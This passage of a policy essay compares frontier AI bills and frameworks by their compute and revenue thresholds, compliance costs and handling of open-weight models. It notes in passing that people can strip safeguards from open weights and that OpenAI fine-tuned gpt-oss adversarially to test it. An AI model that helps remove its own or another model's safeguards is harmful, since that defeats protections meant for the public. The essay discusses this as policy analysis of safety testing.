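The main bipartisan proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. Its rules also start at 10^26 FLOP, but it sorts companies by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. "Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Inspectors licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess the safeguards of "very large" developers, which have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, about five companies are in that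 top tier.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which the company published in June, proposes the European line together with its own test of size.

| | Training compute | Company size | Main duties of the largest developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | No test | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, protect weights |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days |
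| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue | Much the same, but report within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Revenue test | Much the same as California, plus outside audits |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending, in two tiers | Safety framework and yearly audit; licensed inspectors for the top tier |
| Anthropic's framework (proposal) | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million AI revenue, or over $1 billion yearly AI research spending | Tests, an outside evaluator, a risk report every six months |

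Anthropic's size test can be met through either revenue or research spending, so it can cover a lab that has nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, raised about $3 billion before it had a product. California would exempt a lab with no revenue from its fuller duties, even if that lab trained the most powerful model in the world. Anthropic's test would cover the lab once it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. The FRONTIER Act requires both revenue and spending, so the same lab would avoid the duties of a large developer until it had $50 million in revenue.

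### What the same paperwork costs two companies

There are few good estimates of what these laws cost. In one of the best known, a 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a maker of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system from scratch, with written procedures for testing and record-keeping. Frontier laws impose different duties that probably cost more, since they include outside evaluators and tests for rare dangers. The table therefore uses the study's upper figure and a hypothetical cost 100 times higher.

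| Yearly cost of compliance | Start-up with €10 million revenue | Company with €500 million | Frontier lab with €20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| €330,000 | 3.3% of revenue | 0.07% | 0.002% |
| €33 million | 330% | 6.6% | 0.17% |

The same fixed cost takes 2,000 times as large a share of the start-up's revenue as of the lab's, so Sacks is right that fixed costs favour the biggest companies. The start-up loses roughly the pay of a few engineers at the lower cost and has to close at the higher one.

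But few start-ups would have to pay either bill, because training a model above these thresholds is expensive. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second at peak and perhaps a third of that during training. At a rent of $2 an hour, 10^25 FLOP costs about $17 million, 10^26 costs $170 million, and 10^27 costs $1.7 billion, not counting salaries, data and failed experiments. A start-up with €10 million in revenue can't afford even the smallest of these runs without large investors, and Anthropic's size test would exempt it anyway.

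The rules would burden mid-sized developers most. For a developer with €500 million in revenue, the higher compliance cost would take up about 40 times as large a share of revenue as it would for the frontier lab. A developer whose revenue grew from €499 million to €501 million would face the full €33 million at once, so it might put off growing or sell itself to a larger rival. The FRONTIER Act's two tiers soften this jump, though a company that newly qualifies as large has only 90 days to publish its framework if the law is more than nine months old. Lawmakers could also phase in the duties, or have government testers examine mid-sized developers' models for free.

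Fixed fines are too light for large developers. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of the revenue of a lab earning $20 billion. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $600 million for the same lab.

### The dispute over 10^25

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill. The company told Reuters that the draft represented the proposals in its June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Sacks objected the next day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

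David Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei's second essay on pacing. He argued that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about one hundredth of what leading models use, which is about 10^27. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he expects the expense to burden smaller firms and independent developers, while richer laboratories can absorb it.

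His arithmetic is correct. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. But Anthropic's framework covers only companies that also meet a financial threshold. If the bill keeps that threshold, a company that trained a model at 10^25 FLOP would have no new duties unless it also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Very few independent developers do either. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, also describes the framework as covering only the largest developers.

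Sacks's best argument is that the rules would "eventually" reach smaller companies. If the cost of computing falls by a quarter each year, a run of 10^25 FLOP will cost about $4 million in 2031. By then a medium-sized software company with $500 million in AI revenue might train such a model for its own products and become subject to rules for frontier labs. That company would hardly be a start-up, but it might pose no danger. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the criteria every year and would adjust the revenue figure for inflation. Whether that is enough depends on how readily the agency would release companies from the rules.

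Anthropic's fullest public reply did not address this. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, answered four criticisms, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. They concerned state laws, the power to block models, the definition of a catastrophe, and whether the company had learned enough from the summer's incidents. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had given an answer earlier. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, which covers his quarrel with Sacks in October 2025, reports his argument that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups can benefit "the entire ecosystem".

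Cimino was answering people who thought the bill was too weak. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model. It would have to convince a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Mowshowitz points out that the attack on Hugging Face would not have met that standard. Cimino replied that the figures came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

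Charlie Bullock, co-author of *Radical Optionality*, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly in its emergency powers and the rules it lets officials write. He also disliked that the government would not license the auditors, who would then compete to offer labs the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin, of the campaign group Encode, thought passing the draft would leave people less protected from catastrophe than they are under existing law. Both reactions appear in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

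Sacks and these critics could all be right, because he objects to how many companies the bill would cover and they object to how little it would require of those companies. A law could cover five companies and require a great deal of each, and the FRONTIER Act comes closer to that. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order and justify it at a hearing afterwards, and a company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

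### Fixed lines and moving lines

A fixed line covers more models every year. As an illustration, suppose that the largest training run uses 10^27 FLOP in 2026 and grows fourfold each year. Suppose also that developers release five models a year for every tenfold step down from the largest, so that five lie between 10^26 and 10^27 this year and five more between 10^25 and 10^26. If F is the largest run and L is the line, the number of new models above the line each year is

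5 × log₁₀(F/L)

| New models above the line | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line fixed at 10^25 | 10 | 16 | 22 |
| Line fixed at 10^26 | 5 | 11 | 17 |
| Line at a tenth of the largest run | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The real increase is likely to be steeper, because cheaper training attracts new developers. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. A threshold set relative to the largest training run so far would capture only 14 to 16 models a year. The forecast is more than a year old, but it shows the same pattern as the table.

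A threshold that rises over time spares small developers and keeps the number of covered models low enough for a small agency to handle. It also gradually exempts models that were worrying when they were new. In the illustration, the threshold passes 10^27 in 2028, so a new model as large as today's leading models would no longer be covered. If such a model could help someone make a nerve agent in 2026, it could still do so in 2028.

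How dangerous an old model remains depends on the type of harm. Better models help defenders find and fix software flaws, so an old model may become less useful to hackers. Human bodies aren't updated the way software is, so old models may stay just as dangerous in biology.

Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year as methods improve. If that continues, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about two years, and one that takes 10^27 today will take 10^25 in about four. The gap that Sacks objects to therefore equals roughly four years of progress in methods, and federal statutes often last longer than that.

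Anthropic's framework notes that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall and that a capability test may have to replace the compute line. The FRONTIER Act would have officials review the line at least every two years and consider gains in efficiency, but would allow them only to raise it, even though greater efficiency is a reason to lower it. The bill's sponsors probably wanted to assure small developers that the law would never expand to cover them, but the size test could give that assurance while leaving officials free to move the compute line either way.

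### Better signs of danger

Even a well-placed compute threshold would miss some dangerous models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than every threshold in the table, to train the base model behind the reasoning model that alarmed American investors in January 2025. Distillation can also give a small model some of a large one's abilities without much compute. Specialised models of DNA and proteins use relatively little compute, so the executive order that Trump revoked had set a separate, much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data.

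In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that a model's abilities increasingly depend on what a company builds around it and how much computing power the company uses to run it after training. A model that is harmless as a chatbot may be dangerous when it runs a thousand cooperating agents.

Compute still has the advantage that a company knows before it starts training whether it will exceed the threshold, so it can plan and pay for its duties. Better measures lack this advantage because a company does not know what a model will be able to do until it has built it.

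A capability test measures danger much more directly than compute does. For example, testers might see whether a model can break into the software of an imitation bank. But testing costs money, and if the law covers every developer whose model might fail, even the smallest has to take the test to prove that it is exempt. The test may also miss some of what a model can do. Lawmakers can reasonably use compute to decide who takes the test, then use the result to decide which duties follow.

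Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large companies instead of particular models, as American law does in banking and insurance, where products also change quickly. Such rules can cover everything a company does, including what happens before it sells anything. This matters because most of this year's breaches happened while labs were training or testing their models. But the rules would miss a small company that builds something dangerous. Few small companies could do so from scratch at current prices, but more will be able to each year as training costs fall.

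Others would place the duties on deployers. A hospital, for example, would have to check that its diagnostic model works equally well for all patients, whoever built it. Some such rules already exist and make sense, because the hospital knows its patients and the developer does not. But they have two faults as a substitute for rules on frontier labs. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on deployers can be at least as burdensome as rules on models, and that they discourage adoption, which accounts for most of AI's gains. Rules on deployers also do nothing about a model that escapes from a lab before anyone has deployed it.

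These measures work better together. A modest compute threshold could decide who has to take an inexpensive test, ideally one the government pays for. Large companies above the threshold could also face the costly continuing duties, such as embedded evaluators, while a small company would face them only if its model failed the test.

### What open weights are good for

These tests help little once a developer has published a model's weights, because most of the duties in these laws are designed for developers who still control their models. Open models also have benefits that no closed model offers.

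Open weights let a new company skip the most expensive stage of development. In July Sacks said that two American start-ups, Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor, had taken Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on their own data. He argued that treating Chinese open models as tainted by intellectual property theft would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026).

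Open-weight models can also protect privacy. A psychiatric clinic can run one on its own computers, so that no patient's notes leave the building. This works for a Chinese model too, since running downloaded weights does not require sending anything back to China.

Researchers can examine the numbers inside an open-weight model to see how it reaches an answer, and can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. The company that runs a closed model decides what researchers can see and can retire the model at any time. Some research on open models makes AI safer, so a rule that removed strong open models would also slow safety research outside the large labs.

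Open-weight models may also protect customers against the kind of order that cut off Fable 5 in June, because a firm with its own copy of a model can keep using it whatever the model's maker or the maker's government decides.

### A few months behind, and impossible to recall

These benefits are harder to accept because open models appear to be only months behind the frontier. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the gap at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. So if a closed model acquired a dangerous new hacking ability in December 2026, anyone might be able to download a model with a similar ability between March and August 2027.

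The gap varies between tasks, and may be wider in practical use than on the public tests that developers train for. It may also be changing. Mowshowitz's *AI #191* notes that no major Chinese open-weight model was released between 21 September and 16 October. One theory he mentions is that Anthropic and OpenAI had become better at stopping Chinese firms from distilling their models. Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, suggested that the causes were a shortage of computing power and perhaps more talks about safety between Chinese labs and their government. A month is too short to show whether the gap is changing.

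Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, now thinks distillation explains about half of how closely Chinese models follow American ones, up from his earlier guess of 30%. He acknowledges that his employer benefits from that belief, but he also sees evidence that outsiders don't see. If he is right, better defences against distillation would widen the gap between Chinese and American models without restrictions on publishing weights.

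American law has limited power over this because the strongest open models are Chinese. In October the best of them scored 46 on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 39 for Meta's Muse Spark Open, probably the most capable American one. If Congress banned American developers from releasing weights, the stronger Chinese models would still be available to download. Congress could also forbid American companies to use Chinese models, but that would hurt start-ups far more than criminals.

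The other difficulty is that no one can undo the release of a model's weights. Anthropic's framework would, in extreme cases, let an agency restrict access to models already in use, and the FRONTIER Act would allow emergency orders, but neither power would reach copies of the weights that people had already downloaded. People can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so testers should not count on them when judging how dangerous its release would be.

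The FRONTIER Act names the release of weights as an example of a change that may call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, even when the company has been selling the model for months. This puts the check before the only step that can't be undone, and it does not apply to developers of weaker open models.

### Release in stages, tests and stronger defences

One proposal is to release models in stages. A developer first lets a few trusted users try the model, then sells access to it on its own computers, and publishes the weights only after months without serious trouble. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, releasing larger and larger versions of GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT, over nine months. Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April and released an open version by October, though it may have chosen that order for commercial reasons.

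Releasing a model in stages combines some of the advantages of waiting and of use, because the public finds faults while the developer can still withdraw the model. This is a small burden for an established company, but six months without a release could put a start-up out of business if all it does is publish open models. A law that required staged release should therefore probably apply only above a capability threshold.

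A second proposal is to test models before release. Anthropic's framework, the FRONTIER Act and many safety researchers all favour some form of this. Open models need harder tests than closed ones, because testers must consider what a model could do after someone hostile had modified it. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss open-weight models to run more safety tests. Its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and OpenAI released the models after they concluded that even this version did not reach the company's threshold for high risk. OpenAI was judging its own product, but other developers could adopt the method and an outside body could check the results.

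Sacks opposes any test that amounts to government approval, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the companies that signed his July letter do not want restrictions on open-weight models. A rule could meet part of their objection by requiring developers to publish their test results but not to wait for permission to release a model. The public would then learn if a model was dangerous, but the rule would not stop its release.

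Developers can also make an open model less dangerous before anyone downloads it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The resulting model knew little about the subject but performed normally on unrelated ones. Restoring the missing knowledge through further training was much harder than with other safeguards. People can still give the model the missing information themselves, but the method is cheap enough for small developers.

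The third proposal, to make society more resilient, has the widest support. It is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's policy and to Buterin's d/acc. Anthropic devotes half of its framework to it, recommending measures to screen orders for synthetic DNA, watch for new outbreaks, stockpile protective equipment, secure the software that the internet runs on, and replace outdated systems in power grids and hospitals. These measures do not burden small developers, and they help whether the threat comes from a closed model, stolen weights or a foreign open model.

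But they are slow to build, and open models may be only three to eight months behind closed ones. A government that waited for a closed lab to report a dangerous ability would have a few months to finish work that takes years. If it starts sooner, it will have reason to hold back fewer open models.
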